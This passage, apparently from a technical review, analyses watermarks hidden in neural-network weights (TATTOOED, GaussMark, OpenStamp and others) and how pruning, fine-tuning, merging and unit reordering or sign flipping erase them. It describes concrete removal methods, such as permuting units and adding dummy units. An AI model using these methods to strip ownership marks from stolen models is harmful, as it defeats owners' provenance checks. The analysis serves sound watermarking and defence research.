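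The persistent errors seem more likely to have occurred because retraining changed the weights of a few bits much more than the others than because the chips varied in size. The lemma allows for such uneven changes because it includes a separate length of change for each bit. Tondi and colleagues drew the chips from a Laplace distribution, so their sizes do vary, but this variation matters less as S grows. The errors disappeared when they kept 18 weights per bit in the face detector but scattered them over two layers instead of one. In general, though, they saw an advantage in using more layers only when the marked weights would otherwise have filled too much of a layer.

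Stronger marks also helped, though less than the formula predicts. According to the formula, doubling the size of the marked weights should reduce errors as much as using four times as many of them. In the traffic-sign classifier with six weights per bit, doubling the size reduced errors from 9.7% to 2.5%, compared with a predicted 0.5%.

Fine-tuning on the original task damaged the watermark less than retraining on a new task in the face detector and the CIFAR-10 classifier, as expected, but more in the traffic-sign classifier. With 1,024 bits and one weight per bit, fine-tuning the traffic-sign classifier on more traffic signs corrupted 25.9% of the message, while retraining it on CIFAR-10 corrupted 14.2%. Whether an attack is called fine-tuning or retraining evidently doesn't reliably predict how far it moves the weights.

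### A strong mark in a few weights

In Tondi and colleagues' standard setting, the marked weights have the same typical size as the unmarked ones. In radio terms, the signal is as strong as the host, so a few dozen weights per bit are enough, compared with about 109 million for the much fainter mark in the 7-billion-weight example.

The error rates roughly show how much retraining changed the weights. With one weight per bit, the detector misreads a bit whenever its weight changes sign. If the changes follow a bell curve and are independent of the code, an error rate of 16.8% means that a typical change was about 40% of the typical weight. This is much larger than the 1% to 13% changes Altaf measured when developers turned base language models into assistants, but smaller than the changes from long further training on code or mathematics.

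A strong mark could easily harm a network's accuracy, but this one occupied very few of the weights. The largest message in DenseNet169 used 81,920 of about 21 million weights, or 0.4%, and the marked network did slightly better on traffic signs than the unmarked one. Accuracy dropped noticeably when the mark nearly filled a layer. In XceptionNet, marking up to 70% of the weights in four layers raised the error on faces from 0.55% to 4.4%.

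To test compression, Tondi and colleagues removed the smallest weights throughout the network's convolutional layers. Removing up to about 40% hardly affected accuracy. The message had no errors until they had removed more than 60%, and by the time errors appeared, the network was getting more than half its answers wrong. This is better evidence than pruning one layer and reading only the watermark, because it shows that the message was still intact when the network was no longer useful.

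Tondi and colleagues' rounding test is less informative. The message survived rounding the weights to four bits, but even at eight bits the networks failed on about half the test pictures. They based the gap between permitted values on the largest weight in the network, so a few large weights could make the rounding very coarse for the rest. A thief would use a better rounding method, which would also disturb the mark less.

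Tondi and colleagues also cite a constant-weight code that Yasui, Kuribayashi and others designed in 2022 to withstand pruning. Every codeword has the same number of 1s, and an owner can store each 1 as a large weight and each 0 as a small one. Magnitude pruning then sets the small weights to zero, and the decoder still reads them as 0s. If every codeword has 30 ones in 200 positions, the code can carry a message of about 118 bits, and the decoder can read the 30 largest weights as the 1s. In principle, the message survives until pruning reaches the large weights, without any averaging over a long code. The obvious weakness is fine-tuning, since a bit that depends on one weight has no processing gain to protect it.

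### Results that changed with the network

Tondi and colleagues reran the two earlier methods on another network, DenseNet-40, and found them much weaker than the original papers had reported. The table shows the share of bits misread in a 256-bit message on the network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Before retraining | After fine-tuning | After retraining on traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained signs (Uchida and colleagues) | 4.7% | 19.1% | 23.4% |
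| Rounded totals (Li, Tondi and Barni) | 0% | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| Fixed weights (Tondi and colleagues) | 0% | 0% | 0.01% |

Ten epochs of fine-tuning on the original task destroyed the rounded message, although a message embedded in the earlier network with the same method had survived 120 epochs without an error. The narrow bands are a more plausible explanation than unfamiliarity with the method, since two of its three designers ran the new test, using the released code. The message's survival depends on whether the totals move by less than 0.16, and that can easily vary with the network and the learning rate.

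The comparison probably overstates the advantage of the fixed-weight scheme. The scheme's results are identical to those that Tondi and colleagues had already reported for DenseNet169, a much deeper network than DenseNet-40. The scheme also had 40 weights for each bit. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the network and the amount of spreading, rather than from fixing the weights in advance.

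### Adding hundreds of codes at once

TATTOOED, which Pagnotta and colleagues described in 2022 and published at a security conference in 2024, is closer to radio than the other designs. It adds its codes to a trained network without further training. One of the test networks had 198,656 weights and carried a 152-bit message, or about 1,300 weights per bit.

The method encodes the message with an error-correcting code and puts 200 known bits in front of it. At detection, the decoder uses the known bits to estimate the mark's remaining strength and the noise around it. From these estimates, it calculates how reliable each of the other bits is. Marking the network took 11 seconds and checking it took two.

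The detector is informed, meaning that it subtracts the original weights first. The three older detectors had no such help.

The mark appeared to do almost no harm to accuracy, which went from 84.35% to 84.30% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.57% to 97.45% on handwritten digits. Accuracy changed just as little in small networks for sound and text.

Pagnotta and colleagues then tried hard to remove it by retraining. They trained one network on half of a collection of handwritten digits, marked it, and trained it on the other half for 1,000 epochs. They did the same with a larger network, VGG-16, on CIFAR-10 pictures, this time with a one-kilobyte image as the message. They read both messages perfectly after every epoch. They also used REFIT, a published set of fine-tuning attacks meant to remove watermarks, which can use extra unlabelled pictures or penalise changes to the weights that matter most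 for accuracy. Four versions of REFIT weakened the signal somewhat, but none caused an error in the decoded message. (Pagnotta and colleagues also considered a thief who shuffles the weights, which they undo by comparing them with the original.)

A test for false alarms used 50 marked and 50 unmarked networks, and the detector classified all 100 correctly. With only 50 unmarked networks, the test can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 6%. When the code is secret and the message is long, the earlier calculation is much stronger evidence that false alarms are rare.

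### What survives at 99% pruning

According to the abstracts of both versions of the paper, TATTOOED works even when 99% of a network's parameters are altered. The 99% figure comes from a pruning test on VGG-16 with the 152-bit message. In the table below, the measured ratio is the signal strength relative to the noise at the detector. The predicted ratio starts from the measured value at 25% and falls in proportion to the share of weights that survive.

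| Weights removed | Accuracy on pictures | Message bits right | Measured ratio | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84.32% | 100% | 34.6 dB | |
| 50% | 80.66% | 100% | 34.3 dB | 32.8 dB |
| 75% | 10.02% | 100% | 29.9 dB | 29.8 dB |
| 90% | 10.00% | 100% | 26.2 dB | 25.9 dB |
| 95% | 10.00% | 100% | 22.1 dB | 22.8 dB |
| 99% | 10.00% | 100% | 12.5 dB | 15.9 dB |
| 99.75% | 10.00% | 90.3% | 2.1 dB | 9.8 dB |
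| 99.99% | 10.00% | 0% | −6.3 dB | −4.1 dB |

Guessing among the ten kinds of picture would give 10% accuracy. The network was already useless with 75% of its weights removed. Reading the mark with 99% removed confirms that a long code is robust, but this is irrelevant to theft because nobody would steal or sell that network. The row that matters to an owner is 50%, where the network still worked and the signal had barely weakened.

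Pagnotta and colleagues tested pruning and retraining separately, but a thief who wanted to prune more heavily would retrain the network afterwards to recover its accuracy. The combination would be a harder test than either alone, since pruning removes part of the mark and retraining then changes what is left.

The errors near the bottom of the table roughly match what radio theory predicts. At 2.1 dB, a simple correlator would read about 90% of bits correctly, and the decoder got 90.3%, so the error-correcting code was contributing almost nothing at that level. The 0% in the last row can't be an ordinary reading, since random guesses would be right about half the time. Presumably the decoder returned no message.

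Down to 95%, the measured ratio stays within about 1.5 dB of the prediction, which is the √s law for random pruning written in terms of power. The law applies here if the main interference comes from the other bits' codes, which pruning removes along with the signal. Past 95%, the ratio falls faster than predicted. The leftovers that plain subtraction produces at zeroed weights, described earlier, should cause some extra loss.

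If the mark were much smaller than the weights, though, those leftovers would have been the main interference from the start, and the ratio after plain subtraction should have fallen by more than 40 dB between 25% and 99% pruning. It fell by 22 dB. If the pruning was random, the best match is a combined mark about nine times the size of the original weights, which fits every row except 50% and 99.99% to within 1 dB. Pagnotta and colleagues call the pruning random, but a network that lost a random half of its weights would be unlikely to keep an accuracy of 80.66%, so they may have removed the smallest weights first. In that case the mark could be smaller, but still not much smaller than the weights.

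### How strong the TATTOOED mark was

The stated strength of the mark raises the same problem. Pagnotta and colleagues give it as 0.09, which, read literally, means that each code moves every weight up or down by 0.09. The 200 known bits and the 152-bit message require at least 352 codes. Their random signs partly cancel, so together they change a typical weight by

0.09 × √352 ≈ 1.7

If the error-correcting code doubles the length of the message, there are 504 codes and the change is about 2. For the one-kilobyte image, the change would be at least 8.

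Accuracy fell by only about a tenth of a percentage point after changes of that size, and a plot of the weights looked almost the same with and without the mark. Both results are surprising, because a layer that takes in a picture of a handwritten digit has 784 inputs and its weights are typically a few hundredths in size. Adding random numbers of about 2 to all of them would swamp whatever the layer had learned.

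The stated strength and the pruning results suggest a mark larger than the weights, while the accuracy and the plot suggest a much smaller one. A scaling step missing from the description, such as dividing by the number of codes, could explain the stated strength. It wouldn't explain the pruning results unless the detector also skips weights that are zero, and the published algorithm doesn't include that step.

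How much the retraining results show depends on the actual strength of each code. Suppose the mark covers all 198,656 weights of the handwritten-digit network. If the strength is literally 0.09, with 504 codes, retraining would have to change a typical weight by about 13 to lower each bit's z-score to 3. Ordinary training would not do that, so 1,000 epochs without an error would be unsurprising. If each code were a hundredth as strong, a change of about 0.13 per weight would be enough, and surviving 1,000 epochs would be a real achievement. Anyone reusing the scheme would do better to measure how much the mark changes the weights than to copy the 0.09 setting.

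## Experiments on large language models

Most experiments on models with billions of weights look for the watermark in generated text rather than in the weights. This suits an owner who can query a suspect service but can't access its model's weights. It also changes the processing-gain calculation, because the text reflects only the part of the watermark pattern that affects word choice.

### A correlator that reads text

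Of these schemes, *GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) is the closest to spread-spectrum radio. The owner adds random noise, ξ, to one weight matrix, releases the noisy model, and keeps a copy of the noise and the original weights. The noise is the spreading code, but its chips are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ instead of being +1 or −1.

To test a text, the owner runs it through the original model and calculates how much the logarithm of the text's probability would rise or fall if each marked weight increased slightly. This list of slopes, one per weight, is the gradient, g. The owner correlates it with the noise:

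z = Σ ξᵢgᵢ / (σ·√(Σ gᵢ²))

An informed detector that reads weights uses the same formula but replaces g with the difference between the suspect and original weights. The gradient is an imprecise substitute for that difference.

The correlation works because a marked model writes the words its nudges promote slightly more often than an unmarked model does. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "big" or "large", and the owner adds 0.6 to the weight that directly raises the score of "large". The slope for that weight is +0.5 if the model writes "large" and −0.5 if it writes "big", so multiplying by the nudge gives +0.3 or −0.3. These products cancel on average in text from an unmarked model. The marked model writes "large" about 65% of the time, so its products average +0.09. One word provides very little evidence, but the detector adds up the effects of millions of nudges on hundreds of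 words.

If the writer of a text had no access to the noise or the marked model, z follows a standard normal distribution whatever the text says, so the owner can set the false-alarm rate exactly. A threshold of 2.33, for example, gives a rate of 1%. Block and colleagues tested 1,000 tokens in less than a second, and the detector still worked well when they corrupted or removed the prompt.

### Influence counts, not the number of weights

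The z-score depends on the Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the probabilities of the text a model writes. It is a matrix F, the average of ggᵀ over texts from the unmarked model. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the average squared length of the gradient g.

Over texts from the unmarked model, g averages zero, because raising the probability of some texts must lower that of others. The noise multiplies the probability of each text by roughly 1 + Σ ξᵢgᵢ. Over texts from the marked model, the average correlation is therefore the average of (Σ ξᵢgᵢ)², which is about σ² times the trace of F. The denominator of the z-score is about σ times the square root of the trace. Dividing gives, to first order,

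z ≈ σ·√(tr F)

Each token adds to the trace, so the z-score grows with the square root of the text's length. Weights that don't affect the text have a slope of zero and add nothing, so marking more of them would leave z unchanged.

Block and colleagues suggest that bigger models are easier to mark because they have more dimensions. That holds in their simplest example, where every dimension affects the output equally. Their experiments show that the size of each dimension's effect also matters. When they kept the noise out of a matrix's strongest directions, the mark became harder to detect, and excluding more directions made it harder still, although the model also tolerated more noise.

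The trace also determines how much the mark changes the model's output. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the marked model is than the original to write its own text. For small noise it is about half of σ² times the trace, so

z ≈ √(2 × KL divergence)

A mark that barely changes the output is therefore hard to detect in a short text, however many weights carry it. This limit doesn't apply when the owner reads the mark from the weight file, so such a mark can lie largely in directions that don't affect the output.

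In the earlier 7-billion-weight example, nudges a thousandth the size of the weights gave a blind z-score of 84 when the mark was read from the file. By the estimate from Altaf's noise test, they would raise the loss by about 0.00004 per token. If the KL divergence is about the same, a 200-token text would give a z-score of only 0.13, and the owner would need around 450,000 tokens to reach 6. Generating that much text would cost about two dollars at the rate RAND cited, so the mark might still be readable through a suspect service. However, if the thief has fine-tuned the model, the gradient also contains the effects of fine-tuning. These grow with the amount of text as fast as the mark's effect does, so extra text eventually stops helping.

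GaussMark uses much stronger noise in far fewer weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.017 in a matrix of 58 million weights. If the watermarked file had not been altered, an informed reading of it would give a z-score of about 7,600, the square root of the number of weights. A 200-token text typically gives a z-score of about 3, judging by detection rates that later researchers measured on a similar model.

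Block and colleagues found that watermarking caused little loss of quality. Watermarked Llama solved 61.1% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 63.0% for the original, and watermarked versions of Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini did slightly better than their originals. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried many layers and noise levels and kept settings that did well on the same benchmarks.

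### Diluting the mark

Model merging, which averages the weights of two or more models, can test the formula. Merging a marked model with its unmarked original shrinks every nudge by nearly the same factor, so z should fall in proportion.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2025) did this with GaussMark on Llama-2-7B, testing 100 texts of 200 tokens at each setting with a 5% false-alarm rate. The predictions below are based on the first detection rate, converted to a z-score of 3.97 and reduced in proportion to the marked model's share.

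| Share of the original model in the merge | Texts detected | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | |
| 10% | 97% | 97% |
| 30% | 82% | 87% |
| 50% | 68% | 63% |
| 70% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 11% |

The fit is very good, though perhaps partly by luck, because a starting rate of 99% measured on 100 texts doesn't determine the z-score precisely. The fit supports treating the text detector as a correlator whose output is proportional to the size of the pattern.

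Merging with the original model is a severe attack, but a thief can't do it if the owner has kept the original secret. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) tests more ordinary merges, including several fine-tuned models and repeated rounds, and finds that merging with the original approximates the worst case well.

### The theorem behind "Unremovable"

The scheme of Christ and colleagues, which later researchers call Unremovable after its theorem, marks a model by nudging each token's bias in the last layer. It has two detectors, one that reads the biases and one that needs only text. The text detector adds up the nudges of the tokens that appear, counting each token once, and compares the total with a threshold. This is close to GaussMark's correlation, since the slope for a token's bias depends mainly on whether the token appears.

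The theorem for text needs more assumptions than the one for weights. The thief must again be unsure of the original biases, and the text must contain enough different tokens. For enough of those tokens, the model must have had several plausible choices, and the altered model must still be reasonably close to the original in quality. The proof also assumes that the nudges for the tokens in the text are independent and that the thief changes only the biases. Christ and colleagues argue informally that someone who could remove the mark by changing other weights could use the resulting model to learn how to change the biases, but they leave the proof to future work.

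The guarantee is also weak for short texts. The bound on the chance of missing the mark is exp(−ε⁴T), where ε is the standard deviation of the nudges and T is the number of different tokens. At ε = 0.3, the bound is too loose to be useful until a text has about 125 different tokens, and most of the paper's responses of around 300 tokens had fewer than 100.

They tested the text detector on two OPT models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. On the smaller one, it found the mark in at least 80% of responses once ε reached 0.5. They then attacked the larger model by adding more random noise to its biases. With noise as large as the mark, detection stayed above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more. With twice as much noise and ε at 1, detection was still at least 50%, but another language model rated the text 0 out of 100 for quality, compared with about 60 for unmarked text. The comparison with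 radio jamming held in this test, but the attack, like jamming, consisted of adding noise, and they didn't test fine-tuning.

The name is also misleading for most current models. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that prominent open models have no biases in the last layer, so the owner has to add them and a thief can delete them.

### Stronger marks in the text

*MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) starts with a weak GaussMark and strengthens it by reinforcement learning. The model writes texts, and training rewards those with a high GaussMark z-score while penalising poor quality. The table gives the share of 200-token texts detected at a 1% false-alarm rate. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another model, and a rise suggests lower quality.

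| Model and task | Unmarked perplexity | GaussMark: detected, perplexity | MarkTune: detected, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, news | 4.92 | 78.8%, 5.16 | 96.4%, 5.04 |
| Qwen3-4B, answers to questions | 2.67 | 73.4%, 2.83 | 94.2%, 2.78 |
| Llama-2-7B, news | 6.55 | 71.2%, 6.78 | 98.2%, 6.75 |
| Llama-2-7B, answers to questions | 7.86 | 62.2%, 8.13 | 93.0%, 8.19 |

On Llama-2-7B news texts, this raises the typical z-score from about 2.9 to 4.4 without making the text worse. The gain is consistent with the link between z and KL divergence, because that link concerns distance from the original model. To first order, no change to the weights gives a larger average correlation for the same KL divergence than a scaled copy of the noise. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that when they penalised distance from the original model, training did no better than GaussMark at equal quality.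 The improvement came from penalising distance from human text or from a stronger model's output, which let the model move away from the original without writing worse.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) changes the matrix that turns a model's internal state into scores for the next token. It uses 254 secret lists, each containing a quarter of the vocabulary. The added weights favour tokens from different lists depending on the meaning of the passage so far, so a paraphrase should trigger similar preferences.

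Their detector compares the text's probability under the marked and original models. GaussMark's correlation is a first-order approximation to this likelihood ratio, and it detects marked text less reliably than the ratio does when the noise is strong. Using the ratio on GaussMark's texts from Llama-2-7B raised detection from 74% to 92% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. But the ratio has no known distribution for unmarked text, so the owner has to set the threshold from examples and can't calculate the false-alarm rate exactly, as is possible with GaussMark.

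OpenStamp detected at least 99.9% of 200-token texts from Llama-2-7B, with a 1% false-alarm rate. At similar perplexity, Unremovable detected about 87% and GaussMark between 45% and 55%. On four other models, OpenStamp raised perplexity by 15% to 48%, a greater loss of quality than the "minimal" one Bakshi and colleagues describe. MarkTune raised perplexity by 2% to 4%, although the two teams used different models and judges. OpenStamp hardly changed accuracy on three multiple-choice and yes-or-no benchmarks in the models tested.

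### Fine-tuning weakens every mark

Bakshi and colleagues compared four marks on Llama-2-7B. The fourth, distilled KGW, comes from training a model to imitate text that carries an ordinary sampling watermark, so nobody chooses the pattern in the model's weights. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate. The instruction fine-tuning used Alpaca, a collection of example requests and answers.

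| Mark | Unchanged | Rounded to 4 bits | Rounded to 8 bits | Instruction fine-tuning, tested on news | Instruction fine-tuning, tested on requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |
| Unremovable | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| Distilled KGW | 98.6% | 97.6% | 98.8% | 95.2% | 9.0% |
| GaussMark | 84.6% | 85.4% | 84.2% | 77.5% | 30.1% |

Rounding the weights had almost no effect on the watermark, as the calculation for weights predicted. Gloaguen and colleagues found that careful pruning also weakened it little. They still detected GaussMark in 91% to 97% of texts after removing half the weights, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

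Further training on general web text weakened the marks much more. Bakshi and colleagues trained LoRA matrices on about 60 million tokens, and all four marks became steadily harder to detect. OpenStamp remained the easiest to detect, but it may have started with a stronger signal. When a detection rate is near 100%, the z-score can fall a long way with little change in the rate, whereas any weakening of GaussMark, which began at 85%, lowered its rate immediately.

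Gloaguen and colleagues tested three of the marks under full fine-tuning, again on Llama-2-7B. These detection rates allow 5% false alarms.

| Mark | Unchanged | Web text, 500 steps | Web text, 2,500 steps | Mathematics, 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GaussMark | 99% | 48% | 29% | 66% |
| Distilled KGW | 99% | 35% | 22% | 55% |
| Unremovable | 98% | 24% | 23% | 51% |

All the tests were on news-style text, which may explain why fine-tuning on mathematics did less harm. Gloaguen and colleagues found that a mark fades fastest in the kind of text used for fine-tuning. MarkTune also faded under LoRA training on web text, but no faster than GaussMark. Because MarkTune started stronger, Zhao and colleagues could still detect it in a substantial share of texts after 1,500 steps.

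Training on ordinary web text makes the watermark undetectable within a few hundred steps without ruining the model, even though the text contains no trace of the spreading code. These results do not resemble the effect of a jammer's noise.

### Has the pattern left the weights?

A falling detection rate in text could mean that training has erased the nudges, or that they are still in the file but no longer affect the output in the same way. The second explanation is correct for the Unremovable model, which Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA on web text. LoRA couldn't alter the biases that carried the mark, so a detector that read the biases would have found every nudge in place. But detection from text fell from 98% to 62% after 2,500 steps, evidently because the rest of the network had learned to compensate for the nudges.

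The theorem for text does not cover this situation, because it applies only to a thief who changes nothing but the biases, and LoRA changes weights other than the biases.

Full fine-tuning can change the biases, but probably not by much. Bakshi and colleagues, who followed a similar setup, used a learning rate of 0.00002 and the Adafactor optimiser, which normally limits the RMS size of each step to the learning rate. If Gloaguen and colleagues did the same, 500 steps could have moved the biases by at most 0.01, compared with nudges of 0.6. Even if every step worked directly against the mark, the correlator's reading from the file would fall by at most 2%, whereas detection from text had fallen to 24%.

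The evidence for GaussMark is less direct. Its noise had a standard deviation of 0.018, while Altaf's three-hour fine-tuning run on a small Qwen model changed a typical weight by about 0.00055. If the web-text runs made changes of similar size, they could have lowered the reading taken from the weights by at most about 3%.

Such a small change can remove the text signal because the text depends more on some directions in weight space than on others. In the earlier quadratic example, a weight detector kept 68% of its reading after 100 steps. A text detector would keep only about 37%, because it depends almost entirely on the steep directions, which affect the output most and lose most of the mark. With fewer steep directions, training could remove the text signal while barely changing the weights.

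Bakshi and colleagues' instruction fine-tuning experiment supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. They didn't train the matrix that carries OpenStamp's mark, yet detection afterward was only 70% on answers to requests, compared with 100% on news. The rate may be lower because answers leave the model less choice of words, and the comparison doesn't include a detection rate for answers before fine-tuning.

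A model's text can also carry the signal when nobody has added the noise to its weights. Zhao and colleagues trained an unmarked model to match the output probabilities of a MarkTune model, and the unmarked model's text kept most of the signal. Training from the same architecture may, however, have introduced some trace of the noise into its weights.

A simple experiment would settle whether fine-tuning erases the pattern from the weights or only weakens its effect on the text. A researcher would mark a model, fine-tune it, and save a copy every few hundred steps, then calculate one z-score from each copy's weights and another from a fixed amount of its text. Fine-tuning an unmarked version of the model on the same data in the same order would show which weight changes the mark had caused. If both scores fell together, training would be erasing the pattern, but if only the text score fell,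 the pattern would still be in the weights.

The researcher could then test why the signal had disappeared by putting the fine-tuned marked layer back into the original network and generating new text. If the signal returned, fine-tuning's changes to the other layers had been masking it. Otherwise, training had reversed the nudges in the few directions that affect the output.

None of the five papers on these marks reports a z-score computed from the weights of a fine-tuned model with more than a billion parameters. Christ and colleagues have a weight detector, but they use only their text detector in their experiments. Computing the z-score would have taken little extra work, since it requires one multiplication per marked weight and the researchers had already made the fine-tuned models.

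## Attacks that rearrange or replace the weights without knowing the code

Fine-tuning, pruning and rounding leave every weight in its place, so the owner still knows which chip belongs to which weight. A thief can disrupt this matching by reordering the network's internal units, which does not change what the network computes.

### Two units that change places

A hidden unit multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights and adds up the results. It then passes the total on through its outgoing weights, or passes on zero if the total is negative (a common rule called ReLU). Here is a layer with two hidden units, given the inputs 2 and 1:

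| | Incoming weights | Total | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 3, −2 | 4 | 1 |
| Unit B | 1, 4 | 6 | −2 |

The output is 4 × 1 + 6 × (−2) = −8. If a thief lists unit B first and moves its outgoing weight with it, the output is 6 × (−2) + 4 × 1, which is still −8. The swap leaves the output unchanged for any inputs because the order of addition doesn't matter.

Suppose the owner had marked the four incoming weights with nudges of 0.1 and the code + + + −, making them 3.1, −1.9, 1.1 and 3.9. An informed detector subtracts the original weights, multiplies by the code and gets 0.4. After the swap, the file lists 1.1, 3.9, 3.1 and −1.9. The nudges now meet the wrong chips and add up to zero:

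0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0

The detector also subtracts each original weight from the wrong unit. Its reading is 12, and all of that comes from the host weights.

Randomly reordering a layer's units leaves one unit in its old place on average, regardless of the layer's size, so with 4,096 units, only about 1/4,096 of the mark still lines up with the code. If the thief did this throughout the 7-billion-weight model in the earlier example, the blind z-score would drop from 84 to about 0.02.

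The additive-noise model doesn't account for reordering. Reordering replaces most weights with others of the same typical size, which changes the file by about 141% of the weights' size without reducing accuracy. Altaf's random noise was only a tenth as large as that change, but it ruined a small Qwen model.

The lemma about code-blind changes doesn't apply here, because this change depends on the code. The change at each position is the new weight minus the old one, and the old one includes its nudge, so the change contains the entire mark with its signs reversed. The attack on a patch of clear sky worked the same way, except that the attacker had to guess the mark from the picture, which the thief here doesn't need to do.

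### Changing the scale or the sign

A thief can also double unit A's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weight. The unit's total rises from 4 to 8, but its contribution stays the same because 8 × 0.5 equals 4 × 1. This works with ReLU for any positive factor.

Rescaling does less harm to a plain correlator because it preserves the sign of every nudge. If a thief makes half the units ten times larger and the other half ten times smaller, a blind z-score keeps 71% of its value. The owner can recover the rest by dividing each unit's weights by their RMS size before correlating. With informed detection, the owner must restore each unit's original size before subtracting the original weights.

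Reversing signs is worse for the owner. Many networks follow a layer with a normalisation step, which adjusts each unit's output to a standard range and multiplies it by a learned factor. If the thief reverses the signs of both the unit's weights and that factor, the two reversals cancel and the result is unchanged. Doing this to a random half of the units makes half the nudges oppose the code, so the mark adds up to roughly zero even though every weight is still in its place.

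### A crop with far more possibilities

Reordering the weights moves the chips, much as cropping and enlarging an image did in the SpreadMark test. *Find the Lady* (De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "geometric attack", a term borrowed from image watermarking.

A crop moves neighbouring pixels together, so a detector can search for the few numbers that describe it, as Kirovski and Malvar's detector did for changes of speed and pitch. But the units of a 4,096-unit layer can be arranged in about 10^13,019 orders, so no detector could try them all.

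In another way, reordering does less damage to the mark than cropping, because cropping discards pixels while reordering keeps every weight. Each nudge stays attached to its host weight, so an owner who can restore the order recovers the whole mark.

### Nine schemes, no loss of accuracy

*And Then There Were None* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested all three changes on nine published watermarks. The changes required no training data or knowledge of the watermark, and the models performed exactly as before. The table shows the share of message bits misread for five of the schemes.

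| Scheme and where it stores the message | Rescaled | Reordered | Signs reversed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues: averaged weights | 46.9% | 54.4% | 66.3% | 50.6% |
| Greedy Residuals: a layer's larger weights | 2.7% | 47.7% | 52.0% | 52.3% |
| IPR-GAN: signs of normalisation factors | 0% | 46.9% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Lottery Verification: which weights are pruned | 0% | 48.4% | 0% | 48.4% |
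| DeepSigns: average activity of units | 47.5% | 51.9% | 59.4% | 50.6% |

With all three changes together, the error rate was between 48% and 53% for every scheme, about what random guessing would give. The zero error rates are expected, because rescaling can't affect a detector that uses only signs, and neither rescaling nor reversing signs affects which weights are zero. The 66.3% error rate is further from 50% than chance would usually produce, probably because the altered weights still held a trace of the mark with its sign reversed.

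Uchida and colleagues' scheme is also vulnerable to reordering, even though it averages over a layer's filters to make their order irrelevant. A thief can also reorder the filters of the previous layer, which changes the order of the marked layer's inputs and therefore the order of the averages. Yan and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had wrongly thought the scheme immune.

An attacker can erase the message by changing only some of the units. In Uchida and colleagues' scheme, rescaling fewer than 10% of them was enough. In another scheme, errors increased more gradually, with 8% of bits wrong after changes to one unit in sixteen and 46% after changes to half.

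All of these are failures of the published detectors, which rely on each weight being where the owner left it. The experiment didn't include TATTOOED or any detector designed to restore the order of the weights.

### Adding units that do nothing

A thief can also change the number of units. An added unit has no effect if its outgoing weights are zero, or if other added units cancel its contribution. The thief can replace one unit with several copies that together make the same contribution. In *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested these changes on the same nine schemes, again with no loss of accuracy.

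Eight of the nine detectors couldn't run because the marked layer was no longer the size they expected. That is more a weakness in the software than in the mark, so the researchers added a simple repair that discarded the units with the smallest weights until the layer was the right size. Even with this repair, adding fewer than 5% more units defeated the owner's test in most cases, though Lottery Verification held up well.

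Yan and colleagues then considered an owner who knows exactly how the attack works but doesn't use the original model. Copied units have proportional incoming weights, so this owner can find and merge them. The procedure removed all the added units, but none of the nine messages became readable. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the unknown scale of the remaining units. Their attack also shuffles the units, so the owner had presumably lost the order too. They argue that an owner with the original model could recover both the scale and the order, but give no figures.

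### What a thief can rearrange in a transformer

Large language models are transformers, which have more of these symmetries than simple networks do. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, followed by a block of hidden units. The model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, whose positions are called channels, and every layer reads from that list and adds to it.

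| Part of the model | Changes that leave the output the same |
|---|---|
| Hidden units in each layer | Any reordering, and some rescaling |
| Attention heads in each layer | Reordering, sometimes only in groups |
| Query and key matrices in a head | Multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse, within limits set by how the model encodes position |
| Value and output matrices in a head | The same, usually without those limits |
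| Channels | One reordering applied to every matrix in the model, and in many models a rotation |

*Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) proves the result for channels and credits Fernandez and others with discovering it. The proof covers RMSNorm, the normalisation step in the Llama models, which divides the list by its RMS size. Neither reordering nor rotating the list changes that size, but before rotating it, a thief would have to move the step's learned factors into the next matrix.

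A rotation turns each weight into a mixture of thousands of others, so a chip no longer corresponds to a single weight. An owner who has the original model can still estimate the rotation by least squares and undo it. A rotation of 4,096 channels has about 8.4 million free parameters, and a 7-billion-weight model provides far more data than is needed to estimate them.

### Finding each unit by its weights

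The simplest way to restore the order is to compare each unit in the suspect model with each unit in the original. TATTOOED (Pagnotta et al.) does this by calculating the cosine between the two units' incoming weights. If the thief has only shuffled the units, each original unit has a cosine of 1 with exactly one unit in the suspect model. The owner puts the first layer's units back in their original order, reorders the next layer's inputs to match, and repeats this through the network.

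Matching 4,096 reordered units to the originals takes about 17 million comparisons, because the owner can identify each unit separately instead of testing possible orderings of the whole set. If two original units both match the same suspect unit best, standard assignment algorithms can find the best one-to-one matching.

The method works because the owner already knows the host weights, which interfere with blind detection but provide a strong pattern for matching. Two unrelated units with 4,096 random weights each have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, and the best wrong match among 4,096 candidates would reach only about 0.06. A unit whose weights have changed by 12.7%, the largest change Altaf found between a base model and its assistant, still has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with its original.

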